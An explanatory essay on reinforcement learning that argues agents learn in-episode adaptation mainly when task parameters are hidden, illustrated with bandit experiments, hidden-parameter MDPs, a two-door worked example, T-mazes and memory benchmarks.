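# Hidden task parameters and tasks visible in the first observation: when reinforcement learning agents learn to adapt

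## The claim, and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is the information about its surroundings that the designers make available to it. It then chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. A training algorithm repeats this cycle many times and adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

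Much reinforcement learning research has trained and tested agents on exactly the same environment. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticise this practice in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* because the resulting policies often fail on slightly altered versions. The alternative is to train one agent on many variants of a task, such as mazes with different walls or slot machines with different odds. If the agent can see which variant it faces, a single rule that maps each situation to an action may cover all of them. Otherwise, it has to try something and change its behaviour according to what happens.

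According to one claim, an agent trained on many variants of a task learns to adapt during a run only if the variant is hidden and the agent must work it out by acting. If the first observation shows the variant, training would instead produce a policy that responds well to what it observes but learns nothing during the run.

If this is right, a designer can tell from the training environment alone, before any training, whether the finished agent will keep learning. That is useful whether or not the designer wants an agent that adapts. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is of little use unless it can learn where the pots and spices are and remember. Someone who instead wants a system to behave after delivery as it did in testing would want to know which training environments to avoid.

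### Policies and memory

The standard mathematical model of these problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a rule that gives the reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ..., where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

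In an MDP, the agent sees the whole state. In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), it receives an observation that may leave out something important, as a card player sees only one hand. This difference affects what a policy should take as input. A reactive, or memoryless, policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. A history-dependent policy may use all the observations, actions and rewards so far. Kirk and colleagues point out that only a history-dependent policy can be adaptive.

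Most current agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights that training adjusts. A feedforward network computes its output from the current input alone, so it can carry out only a reactive policy unless that input includes information from earlier steps. A recurrent network also has internal activations, called the hidden state, that it carries from one step to the next and updates each time, so it can carry out a history-dependent policy. However, it may not learn to use the hidden state as memory, in which case it behaves like a reactive agent.

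An episode is the period during which the task variant stays the same and the agent keeps its memory. An attempt is one try within an episode. For example, an agent might get ten attempts at the same maze in one episode, then start the next episode in a new maze with its memory wiped. In-episode adaptation is a change in the agent's behaviour during an episode, with its weights fixed, in response to evidence about the current variant. An agent that becomes more careful only because time is running out has not adapted in this sense, since it is not responding to evidence about the variant.

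### Agents that learned to play bandits

The best-known demonstrations of such adaptation are in two papers from the same month, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). Both trained recurrent agents on bandit problems. A bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", each with its own unknown probability of paying out. The player has a limited number of pulls and must divide them between exploring (finding out which arm is good) and exploiting (pulling the arm that looks best so far).

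Duan and colleagues drew each arm's payout probability at random between 0 and 1, let the agent play that bandit for 10, 100 or 500 pulls, and then drew a new bandit. After each pull, the network received its last action and the resulting reward. Its hidden state carried over between pulls but reset with each new bandit. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise total reward over the whole episode, so a pull that earned little could still be worth making if it improved later choices. *RL²* is short for reinforcement learning squared, because a slow algorithm that adjusts the weights produces a fast one that runs in the activations. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, still explains the method this way and treats exploration as an implicit result of maximizing reward over the whole episode.

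On 1,000 new bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls each, the trained agent averaged a total reward of 83.5. Random play averaged 49.9, and the Gittins index, a classical strategy that is optimal for endless play with discounting, averaged 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent averaged 438.9, below the Gittins index's 463.7. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same network architecture to copy the Gittins index's moves, and the copy performed as well as the original. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it. Even when adaptation is useful, reinforcement learning may produce less of it than the network is capable of.

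The version by Wang and colleagues is clearer about frozen weights. They trained an agent on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new ones. The agent did better than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, and somewhat worse than the Gittins index. Since its weights could not change, the agent had to store anything it learned about a new bandit in its activations. As a control, they removed the reward from the network's input during training and changed nothing else. Performance dropped to chance, which is good evidence that the agent had been using information about the current bandit.

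Another of their experiments shows exploration clearly. Of eleven arms, one gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, an amount that encoded which arm gave 5. Each episode lasted five pulls. Ignoring the last arm and trying the others one by one, then staying with the best if it turns up, earns 11 on average. Pulling the last arm once and then the best arm four times earns an average of 0.55 plus 20, or 20.55. The agent learned the second strategy.

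The agents learned a strategy fitted to their task distribution, which is the set of variants an agent trains on, together with their probabilities. Wang and colleagues also used bandits whose two arms were linked, so that the payout probabilities always added up to 1 and each pull of one arm gave information about the other. Agents trained on linked arms did better on linked bandits than agents trained on independent arms, but worse on independent bandits.

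They then moved from slot machines to pictures, using a computer version of psychologist Harry Harlow's experiment on monkeys. Two unfamiliar images appear and swap sides at random between attempts. One of them brings a reward throughout the episode. The first choice can only be a guess, but from the second attempt on, the successful agents always picked the rewarded image, even among images that had never appeared in training. Only 43% of the training runs with the best settings produced such agents, which again shows that training doesn't always produce the adaptation a task requires.

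This line of work, called meta-reinforcement learning, trains agents across a distribution of tasks so that they acquire a way of learning new ones. Beck and colleagues distinguish an outer loop, which adjusts the weights over many tasks, from an inner loop, which adapts to the task at hand. In some methods the inner loop changes weights too. MAML, for instance, learns initial weights from which a few steps of ordinary training are enough for a new task. The claim about hidden variants concerns agents like those of Duan and Wang, whose inner loop runs in the activations of a network with fixed weights. In-episode adaptation by a procedure that the network acquired in training can fairly be called "inner learning", although researchers dispute how much adaptation should count as learning and whether it arises by default.

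Duan and colleagues also explained why their set-up should produce adaptation. They argued that as long as different bandits call for different strategies, the agent must act on its belief about which bandit it is in, and so it must integrate past actions and rewards. This supports the half of the claim about hidden variants. The bandit experiments provide no evidence about visible variants, because the agent could not observe the odds of any bandit in either paper.

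(A warning for anyone who goes to the originals: what Duan and colleagues call a trial is an episode in the sense used here, and their episodes are attempts. For Wang and colleagues an episode is an episode and a trial is an attempt.)

### Contexts, shown and hidden

A task parameter is a quantity that differs between variants of a task but stays fixed during an episode. In the bandits, the task parameters were the payout probabilities. Two formal models add task parameters to the MDP, and they differ mainly in whether the agent observes them.

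In a contextual MDP, the task parameter is called the context. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) defines the state as s = (c, s′), where the context c stays constant throughout an episode and s′ may change from step to step. An agent that observes the full state therefore observes the context, so nothing about the task variant is hidden from it.

However, the term "contextual MDP" does not by itself establish whether the agent can see the context, because papers use it for both cases. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced it in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, mainly for hidden contexts. Their example was a website that must infer its visitors' age and gender from their clicks. They mentioned observable contexts as the simplest scenario and then set them aside. Papers from 2025 still differ. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement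 Learning from Few Training Contexts* assumes that the agent fully observes the context, whereas in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* the agent has to infer properties such as gravity and friction from its own interactions.

The hidden-parameter MDP is less ambiguous. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced it for tasks like swinging a bat of unknown weight and length. A parameter θ is drawn at the start of each episode, affects how the state responds to actions, and stays fixed until the next episode. The agent never observes θ but knows when a new episode begins. For any given θ, the task is an ordinary MDP. In this original version, only the dynamics vary, and the reward rule is the same for every bat. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) lets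 the reward depend on the hidden parameter as well, as when a robot arm has to deliver an unknown load to an unknown place. Bandits need this wider version because their arms differ only in the rewards they give.

A hidden-parameter MDP is a POMDP whose unobserved part never changes. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, describe meta-reinforcement learning this way and explain that an ideal agent would track the belief state, which is the probability of each possible task given the history so far. These probabilities start at the frequencies of the task distribution. After each step, the agent multiplies each task's probability by the likelihood of the latest outcome under that task, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In a linked bandit whose first arm wins with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely at the outset, one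 win on that arm raises the probability that its win rate is 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second win raises it to 81/82, about 0.99. The best policy needs only the current state and the belief state. Few trained networks compute such a belief explicitly, but *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that if training in the manner of *RL²* fully succeeds, the network behaves, with no further change to its weights, like the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest average reward given the task distribution.

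The same distinction separates two research fields, multi-task reinforcement learning and meta-reinforcement learning. Beck and colleagues write that a multi-task agent has access to a correct description of its task, while a meta-reinforcement learning agent must identify the task for itself. They consider multi-task learning generally easier because the agent doesn't need to explore to find out which task it faces.

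### Seeds, decoration and parameters that matter

The claim concerns only decision-relevant parameters, which vary between episodes and change which action is best. A task is visible if the agent can read all of these parameters from the current observation at every step, including the first. It is hidden if at least one of them appears in no single observation, so the agent must infer it from the results of its actions.

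Level seeds are the most common source of confusion about whether a task is hidden. Procgen is a suite of video games whose levels are generated by a program, and a number, the seed, fully determines each level. In the standard protocol, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, the agent trains on 200 seeds and is tested on the full range of levels. The agent is never told the seed, but it doesn't need it. It needs the positions of the walls and enemies, which may all be visible on the screen. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes a common setting, which it says covers several Procgen environments, in which the tasks differ only in their starting state. If the first observation shows that state in full, the agent can see the level without knowing the seed. But a generator could also use the seed to set something that never appears on the screen, such as which of two identical keys fits the lock. Whether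 a generated environment hides anything therefore depends on what the seed controls and how much of that the agent sees.

Tasks can also differ only in decoration. In the Distracting Control Suite, another benchmark that Kirk and colleagues discuss, a set of numbers determines the colours of objects in a movement task, among other things. The colours can make the task harder, but they don't change which actions the policy should take.

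Some hidden physical parameters don't change what an agent should do. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested their method on cartpole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, and varied the pole's mass and length. They note that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the cart should move left when the pole falls to the left, whatever the pole's mass or length. An agent trained on many such poles therefore gains nothing by working out which one it has.

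Some papers let the hidden quantity drift instead of keeping it fixed, as does the definition in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025). In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the payout probabilities changed during the episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others, so the task parameter was the speed of change. The agent was not told the speed and had to infer it from its rewards. Judging by a model fitted to its choices, the agent revised its estimates faster in episodes where the probabilities changed quickly.

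### Two doors

A small example lets us compare visible and hidden tasks with everything else equal. An agent stands before two doors, left and right. One door has a prize worth 1 behind it, and the other has nothing. The agent opens one door, receives its reward, and returns to the start for the next attempt. An episode has ten attempts, with no discounting. At the start of each episode, the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and it stays there for all ten attempts. The task parameter is the winning door, so the task distribution has two variants, each with probability one half.

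The example has three versions:

- In version A, a sign names the winning door at every attempt.
- In version B, there is no sign.
- In version C, the sign shows at the first attempt and is gone from the second on.

Version A is a visible task, a contextual MDP whose context the agent can observe. Version B is a hidden task. It is a hidden-parameter MDP in the wider sense of Perez and colleagues, since the door affects only the reward. It is also the linked bandit of Wang and colleagues with the reward probabilities set to 0 and 1, so opening either door reveals where the prize is. Version C fits neither definition because its first observation shows everything the agent needs and its later observations show none of it.

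In all three versions, the agent observes the two doors, and the sign when there is one, but not its previous choice or the reward for it. Past actions and rewards are part of the history, which only an agent with a memory can use. Duan and colleagues instead included the last action and reward in the input. In version B, that would make the two kinds of policy harder to distinguish, because a memoryless policy could then repeat the last choice if it won a prize and switch doors if it didn't.

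## Why a visible task makes a memoryless policy optimal

When a sign names the winning door at every attempt, an agent gains nothing by remembering earlier attempts. The same holds for visible tasks in general, as long as nothing else of importance is out of sight. The argument has three steps:

1. If the agent observes the task parameter as part of the state, the whole task distribution is a single MDP.
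2. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards has an optimal policy that is reactive and deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state.
3. The best reactive policy therefore earns as much as the best history-dependent policy, so training offers no extra reward for remembering anything.

The value of memory is the difference between those two returns on the same task distribution. By the argument above, this difference is zero for visible tasks.

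### One large MDP

Training on many variants looks like training on many MDPs, one for each value of the task parameter. They merge into one if the agent can see the parameter. In the notation of Ghosh and colleagues, the state is then (c, s′), with c the fixed parameter and s′ the rest. The environment draws c from the task distribution, and each action a changes only s′, according to the rules of variant c:

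P((c, s″) | (c, s′), a) = P_c(s″ | s′, a)

The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so the combined process is an MDP. Version A of the two-door game has two such states, "the sign says left" and "the sign says right", and each episode stays in one of them.

This step also requires the agent to see s′. In a card game with its rules printed on the table, the agent can see which variant it is playing but not its opponent's hand. Remembering which cards have been played therefore helps the agent, even though it learns nothing about the variant by doing so.

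### The proof

The second step is a textbook result, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Let v(x) be the highest expected return from state x, and let y stand for the next state. Then

v(x) = maxₐ Σ_y P(y | x, a) [r(x, a, y) + γ v(y)]

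In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The equation has exactly one solution. Putting two guesses for v into the right-hand side shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size. Since γ is below 1, repeating the calculation makes every guess converge to the same v.

The policy that picks an action attaining the maximum in each state is reactive and deterministic, and its expected return from x is v(x). To compare it with a policy that has perfect memory, suppose that the second policy reaches x after some history, acts once, and then receives v(y) for the next state y. The history can affect the probability of choosing each action, but not the action's expected payoff in x. The second policy's expected payoff is therefore a weighted average of the actions' expected payoffs, the largest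 of which is v(x), so it can't exceed v(x).

The same reasoning applies to any number of steps H. The rival policy's expected reward over H steps, plus γᴴ times the expected value of the state it ends in, is at most v(x). As H grows, the last term goes to zero, so the rival's expected return is at most v(x). Jamieson, in a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, points out that this is surprising because a policy that uses only the current state matches even policies that change over time, randomize and use the entire history.

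RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of online lecture notes, gives a different proof that also establishes a stronger result. A policy's return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Given a history-dependent policy and a starting distribution, a memoryless policy that chooses actions in the same proportions in each state reproduces these frequencies, and so earns the same return. In a fully observed task, then, an agent without memory can get any return, high or low, that an agent with memory can get. For example, an agent in version A that alternates between the winning and the losing door earns 5 in ten attempts, and an agent that tosses a coin each time earns the same on average.

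The theorem also implies that, for a visible task, the same policy is optimal whatever probabilities the designers choose. In Grand-Clément's version, a single policy is best from every starting state, and the task distribution affects only the starting state of the large MDP. If the designers put the prize behind the left door in 90% of episodes instead of 50%, following the sign is still optimal. Hidden tasks lack this property. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that in a POMDP there may be no reactive policy that is best in every underlying state. In version B, always opening the left door is the best policy when the prize is on the left and the worst when it is on the right.

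The theorem's conditions need some care because the two-door game has ten attempts and no discounting. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech handle such cases by working backwards from the last step, calculating the value of each state with one step left, then with two, and so on. The resulting policy depends only on the current state and, in some cases, the number of steps left. For example, a delivery robot with two minutes left should fetch the near parcel, even if it would fetch a farther one with an hour left. Grand-Clément deals with this by making a separate copy of each state for every time step, which amounts to putting a clock in the observation. Without a visible clock, an agent may do better by counting its own steps, which uses memory but is not in-episode adaptation.

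With infinitely many actions, there may be no best policy. RL Theory gives the example of choosing a positive whole number a for a reward of 1 − 1/a, where a larger number is always better. A reactive policy can still get a reward arbitrarily close to 1, so memory doesn't help in this case either.

### What replaces the state when the task is hidden

If the agent cannot see the task parameter, the proof fails where it assumes that an action's worth depends only on what the agent observes. The worth of opening the left door depends on where the prize is, and past rewards carry information about that. The best policy uses this information through the belief state, which Humplik and colleagues write, for a hidden task w after t steps, as

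b_t(w) ∝ p(w) p₀(x₀ | w) ∏ᵢ P(rᵢ, xᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ, aᵢ, w)

Here p(w) is the frequency of task w in the task distribution, p₀ is the probability of the first state, and i runs from 0 to t − 1. The symbol ∝ means that the values are rescaled to sum to 1.

The formula leaves out the probability that the agent would choose its actions. The agent chose them without access to w, so this probability is the same for every w and cancels in the rescaling. Someone who watched a recording of another player's moves and rewards would therefore reach the same belief as the player. Humplik and colleagues used this when they trained a separate network to estimate the belief, because they could reuse episodes from earlier versions of the policy. The designers know the true task during training, so they could supply it as the correct answer, and the agent no longer needed it after training.

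The belief makes it possible to turn the hidden task back into an MDP. Take the pair (x, b) as the new state, where x is the observed state and b the current belief. If the agent takes action a, the probability of receiving reward r and reaching x′ is

Σ_w b(w) P(r, x′ | x, a, w)

and Bayes' rule, applied to that outcome, turns b into the next belief. Neither step needs anything from further back than the current pair, so the pairs (x, b) form an MDP of their own, which Beck and colleagues call a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In an episode of limited length with finitely many possible outcomes, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, and the theorem applies as before. This is why an optimal policy can react to the current state and belief alone. The agent needs memory because it can't read b off the current observation.

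Visible tasks are a special case of this construction. After the first observation, the belief b puts all its probability on the true task and stays there for the rest of the episode. Since the agent can read the task again at every step, b adds no information beyond x.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why a trained network can match these calculations without carrying them out. They begin with prediction, where the best forecast of the next observation is

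P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past)

The formula averages the forecasts for each possible task θ, weighted by the probability of that task given the past. These weights change with every observation, so the forecast adapts. Among all the training episodes that began with the same past, the tasks occur in the proportions P(θ | past), so the continuations occur with the frequencies in the formula. A network with enough memory and training that fits these continuations will therefore approximate the Bayesian forecast without applying Bayes' rule.

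Such a network must store a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the task. For a die of unknown bias, the number of times each face has come up is enough. For version B, three memory states are enough ("don't know yet", "left" and "right"). Humplik and colleagues note that acting optimally often requires less than the full belief. Ortega and colleagues add that the forecasts approach the truth as data accumulate, although the belief may never settle on one task. If two tasks always produce the same outcomes, the agent can't tell them apart and doesn't need to.

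### The two doors, calculated

In version A, following the sign earns 1 at every attempt, or 10 in an episode. No policy can earn more than 10, so the value of memory is 0.

In version B, let p be the agent's probability that the prize is on the left, and let V_n(p) be the best expected return with n attempts left. Opening either door reveals where the prize is, after which the agent can collect 1 at each of the remaining n − 1 attempts. The Bellman equation for the belief MDP therefore gives

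V_n(p) = max(p, 1 − p) + (n − 1)

With ten attempts and p = ½, this is 9.5, because the agent misses half a prize on average on its first guess and nothing afterwards.

A reactive policy sees the same two doors every time. If it opens the left door with probability q, its chance of a prize at each attempt is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is, so it earns 5. Showing it the attempt number wouldn't help, because each door would still have a ½ chance of hiding the prize. The value of memory in version B is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5.

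That value depends on episode length and the task distribution as well as on what is hidden. Suppose the prize is behind the left door with probability p of at least ½ and the agent has N attempts. The best history-dependent policy earns N − 1 + p, and the best reactive policy, which always opens the left door, earns Np. The difference is (N − 1)(1 − p). With a single attempt it is zero, because the agent has no later attempt in which to use what it learns. With ten attempts, it is 0.9 when p = 0.9, compared with 4.5 when p = ½.

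In some hidden tasks, randomness can make up for part of the missing memory. Suppose that the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each empty door it opens, and the episode ends when it finds the prize or after ten attempts. An agent with a memory has an average penalty of 0.5, because it guesses wrong once in half of the episodes. A reactive agent that always opens the same door receives a total penalty of 10 in half of the episodes, or 5 on average. If it tosses a coin to choose a door at each attempt, its average penalty is only about 1. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* proves that the best reactive policy needs no randomness at observations that only one underlying state can produce. Randomness can help here because the agent sees the same two doors whichever one hides the prize.

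### Agents may remember even when it earns nothing

The theorem guarantees that an optimal reactive policy exists, but other optimal policies may depend on history. Under Grand-Clément's optimality conditions, a reactive policy may choose any action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. RL Theory calls ties between such actions "extremely common", and a history-dependent policy can use its memory to break them and still be optimal.

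An agent can also use memory in place of the current observation. In version A, an agent might read the sign once and rely on memory for the remaining nine attempts, earning 10. Another agent might follow the sign but have a fallback rule, "if the door you just opened was empty, try the other one". It also earns 10, and never uses the rule because the sign is always right in training. If the designers later installed a sign that was sometimes wrong, this second agent would adapt and a purely reactive one would not. Training on return alone does not favor one over the other. Ghosh and colleagues compared agents that differed in a similar way on an image-labelling task. Three did equally well in training, but on new images one repeated its wrong guesses while another worked through the remaining labels.

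Even when relying on memory reduces the reward, the reduction may be small. An agent that uses the strategy for version B in version A, ignoring the sign and opening a door to see what is there, earns 9.5 instead of 10, losing reward only on the first attempt. The incentive to read the sign instead is therefore weaker than the contrast between "visible" and "hidden" might suggest.

So when the task is visible, adapting within an episode earns no extra reward, but an agent could still learn to do it. Whether a recurrent network trained on visible tasks learns to adapt depends on the network and the training algorithm, which the theorem doesn't cover.

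### When finding out costs too much

The other half of the claim, that hidden tasks produce adaptation, also needs a qualification. Suppose version B had a third door that gave a reward of 0.96 every time. The task would still be hidden, because the prize would be behind the left or the right door, and knowing which would change the best action, since 1 is more than 0.96. But an agent that always opened the safe door would earn 9.6, while one that looked for the prize at once would earn 9.5. Looking later would earn even less, because each attempt first spent at the safe door would give up another 0.04. The best policy therefore never finds out where the prize is, so it is reactive and the value of memory is zero.

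Looking for the prize earns an expected 0.5 on the first attempt, 0.46 less than the safe door's 0.96, but 0.04 more than the safe door on each later attempt. Over 12 attempts, the safe door earns slightly more in total, 11.52 against 11.5. Over 13, searching earns more, 12.5 against 12.48, and over 100 it earns 99.5 against 96. The doors, rewards and observations are the same in each case, so only the length of the episode determines whether an optimal agent adapts.

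Discounting can have the same effect as a short episode. If the attempts went on forever with discount factor γ, always taking the safe door would be worth 0.96/(1 − γ) and searching would be worth 0.5 + γ/(1 − γ), so searching would be better only if γ were above 0.92. An engineer who sets γ to 0.9 for unrelated reasons would remove the incentive to adapt without changing the task.

Designers can also keep early exploration from lowering the return. Beck and colleagues describe training objectives that don't count the first few attempts. In the safe-door example, if the first of the ten attempts doesn't count, the searching agent earns 9 over the other nine and the cautious one earns 8.64, so searching is optimal again.

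The value of memory therefore predicts adaptation better than whether the task is hidden. No agent needs to adapt when that value is zero, but a reactive policy misses some reward when it is positive. Even then, the agent may only need to remember something it saw, as in version C, where the sign disappears after the first attempt.

### Memory outside the network

These calculations depend on what counts as the current observation. Beck and colleagues include the previous action and reward in it. With that input, a feedforward network in version B can play "win-stay, lose-shift" and earn 9.5, the most any policy can earn. If this policy is called reactive, the value of memory comes out as zero even though the task is hidden.

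Inputs from the previous step should therefore count as memory, as should several past video frames supplied together. How much one step of memory helps depends on the task. It is enough in version B because a single outcome reveals the task. In a linked bandit whose arms give a reward with probability 0.9 and 0.1, win-stay, lose-shift leaves the good arm whenever that arm gives no reward, which happens on one pull in ten. In the long run, the agent is on the good arm 90% of the time and averages 0.82 rewards per pull, compared with 0.5 for guessing and nearly 0.9 for an agent that keeps a full tally.

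An agent can also store information in its surroundings. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019), an agent moved its gaze across a simulated screen. Two flashes appeared, separated by a random interval of 10 to 100 frames, and the agent then had to let the same amount of time pass before looking at a target. The interval was a hidden parameter because no single image showed it. The recurrent agent solved the task using its memory. Activity in its hidden state rose steadily between the flashes and fell again afterwards, like a counter.

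The feedforward agent also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash, its gaze moved along a fixed path. At the second flash, the gaze switched to another path that ended at the target, and the farther it had already travelled, the longer it took to get there. The agent could therefore use the position of its gaze on the screen, which it could read at every step, to tell how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after the biologists' term for how animals coordinate through traces they leave in their environment.

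This clock worked less well than the recurrent agent's counter. The feedforward agent's timing varied more, drifted towards the average for the shortest and longest intervals, and transferred less well to intervals that had not occurred in training. It was also harder to learn. When Deverett and colleagues calculated the training updates over stretches of 10 steps instead of 100, the feedforward agent's performance fell severely, while the recurrent agent's did not. The agents observed the interval directly and did not have to infer it from the results of their choices, so the experiment is evidence about where memory can reside, not about exploration.

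The figure of 5 for reactive policies in version B therefore depends on the agent returning to an unchanged starting point after each attempt. If opened doors stayed open and showed what was behind them, the second observation would reveal the answer, and a policy with no memory would earn 9.5. A designer who removes an agent's recurrent connections to prevent adaptation must also check whether the agent's actions change the environment in ways it can later observe.

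## Remembering a cue and inferring a rule

In version C of the two-door game, the sign shows the winning door at the first attempt and then disappears. An agent with a memory reads the sign, stores one bit ("left" or "right") and opens the same door ten times, earning 10. A reactive agent also wins on the first attempt, because it can see the sign. After that it sees only the doors and has to guess, so it earns 1 + 9 × ½ = 5.5 on average.

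The value of memory is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5, the same as in version B (9.5 − 5), but the agent has to do different things in the two versions. In version C, the belief state is certain from the first observation and never changes, so the agent runs no experiment and could ignore its rewards. In version B, the first attempt is an experiment, and its result determines the other nine choices.

Withholding the rewards shows the difference. An agent that remembers everything it saw and did, but never finds out whether it won, still earns 10 in version C. In version B it earns only 5, the same as an agent with no memory. Wang and colleagues ran this control on their bandit agents, which dropped to chance performance without the reward input.

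In a cue-then-hide task, the answer appears in one observation but not in later ones, so the agent only has to remember it. An agent in a never-revealed task must instead infer the answer by acting, observing the outcome and updating its belief, because no observation contains it.

Cue-then-hide tasks show that the claim about visible variants needs rewording. In version C, the first observation shows the variant, but the best policy is not reactive because the agent has to remember the cue. The claim still holds if storing an answer doesn't count as learning to adapt. That seems reasonable here, since an agent that opens the same door ten times hasn't changed its behaviour.

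### The T-maze

The T-maze is the standard task in which the agent sees a cue that is then hidden. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) uses a version in which the agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a "road sign" indicates whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the other end. The corridor and the junction give no further hint. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one a reward of −0.1. Either turn ends the episode, so the agent never gets to act on the outcome.

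The task requires one bit of memory, but learning to use that bit is hard. Bakker compared an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that learn when to store, keep and discard information) with a simpler recurrent network and a table-based controller that could switch a single memory bit on and off. The table-based controller did worst. The LSTM succeeded in all ten training runs for corridors of up to 50 steps and less often in longer ones. Early in training, the agent wanders, so it takes even longer to get from the sign to the junction, and its histories vary greatly. It has to learn to walk straight before it can easily discover that the sign matters.

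Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, call this design the passive T-maze because the agent sees the sign without having to do anything. In their version, a correct finish earns 1, and the best reactive policy earns 0.5 by guessing at the junction. They compared LSTMs with transformers, which have direct access to a stretch of past observations instead of compressing them into a hidden state. The transformer agents solved mazes in which the sign was up to 1,500 steps back, while the LSTM agents began to fail at 250. However long the corridor is, the agent only has to remember one bit, and it has nothing to work out because that bit means the same thing in every episode.

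### Mortar Mayhem

A cue can hold much more than one bit. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2022) introduced Mortar Mayhem, a grid game in which the agent watches a series of commands, such as "up", "right" or "stay", and then carries them out in order. The agent has five steps for each command. Each command it completes earns a reward of 0.1, and a mistake ends the episode. The standard game has ten commands with five options each. If every combination is allowed, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences, and the agent has to store about 23 bits.

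Pleines and colleagues trained recurrent agents on 200, 500 or 1,000 level seeds and tested them on new ones. The agents trained on 1,000 seeds did well on new levels, those trained on 500 got a return of less than 0.6 out of a possible 1, and those trained on 200 did far worse. A thousand sequences are a tiny fraction of the 9.8 million possible, so the successful agents must have learned to store and follow commands in general.

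An arrow pointing up meant "up" in every training episode, so the agents learned what the arrows mean through changes to their weights. Calling this learning from instructions would be misleading, because during an episode the agents only needed to store which arrows they had seen.

More training levels don't always help, even on a cue task. The same paper covers the ballet task, in which the agent watches several dancers, one after another, and then must pick the one that performed a particular dance. Agents solved the training levels easily but could do worse than chance on new levels, and increasing the number of training seeds from 500 to 1,000 didn't help. An agent with a high training score may therefore still be unable to store a new cue.

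Pleines and colleagues also tried a version of Mortar Mayhem that displays the task parameter, all ten commands, at every step. The agents still needed recurrence to keep track of which commands they had already carried out, because the observation did not show their progress.

### Tasks that never show the answer

Bandits are the simplest tasks whose hidden parameters are never revealed. The agent has to update its memory after each pull, whereas in a T-maze it only has to remember a cue seen at the start. In a bandit with two independent arms, the relevant record is the number of wins and losses on each arm. After 100 pulls, 176,851 different records are possible, though a good player can treat many of them alike.

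What the agent can know also depends on what it has tried. In Mystery Path, one of the games in *Memory Gym* (2023), the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path, and a step off the path sends it back to the beginning. The agent learns whether a square is safe by stepping on it, and must then remember both the safe route so far and its earlier missteps. Memory Gym also includes Mortar Mayhem, so the benchmark contains a task of each kind, and an average score over the two would hide the difference.

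### Cues that the agent must find

Some tasks require exploration but no inference. In the active T-maze of Ni and colleagues, the sign is one step to the left of the starting point, and the junction is to the right. The agent has to go left, read the sign, and then walk the whole corridor. The step to the left brings no reward itself and helps only at the final turn.

With this small change, neither kind of network solved the maze at a length of 250, although transformers had solved the passive maze at 1,500. The agents did reach the junction, and the passive maze had shown that the transformers' memory was long enough. Ni and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action led to a later reward. An agent that solves the active maze has learned to look for information, but the sign still gives it the answer in a familiar form.

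In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, one arm's payout encoded the position of the best arm. The code stayed the same throughout training, so the agent didn't have to compare the other arms by trying them. This makes the task closer to an active T-maze than to an ordinary bandit.

If an agent can either look for a cue or experiment, the better choice depends on how much reward each option loses. Suppose reading the sign in the two-door game uses one of the ten attempts. The agent then earns 9 by reading it and an average of 9.5 by opening a door without reading it, so it should ignore the sign. With K doors and one prize, trying the doors in turn wastes (K − 1)/2 attempts on average. With three doors, both strategies earn an average of 9, and with four or more, reading the sign is better. The T-maze doesn't offer this choice because the episode ends at the first turn.

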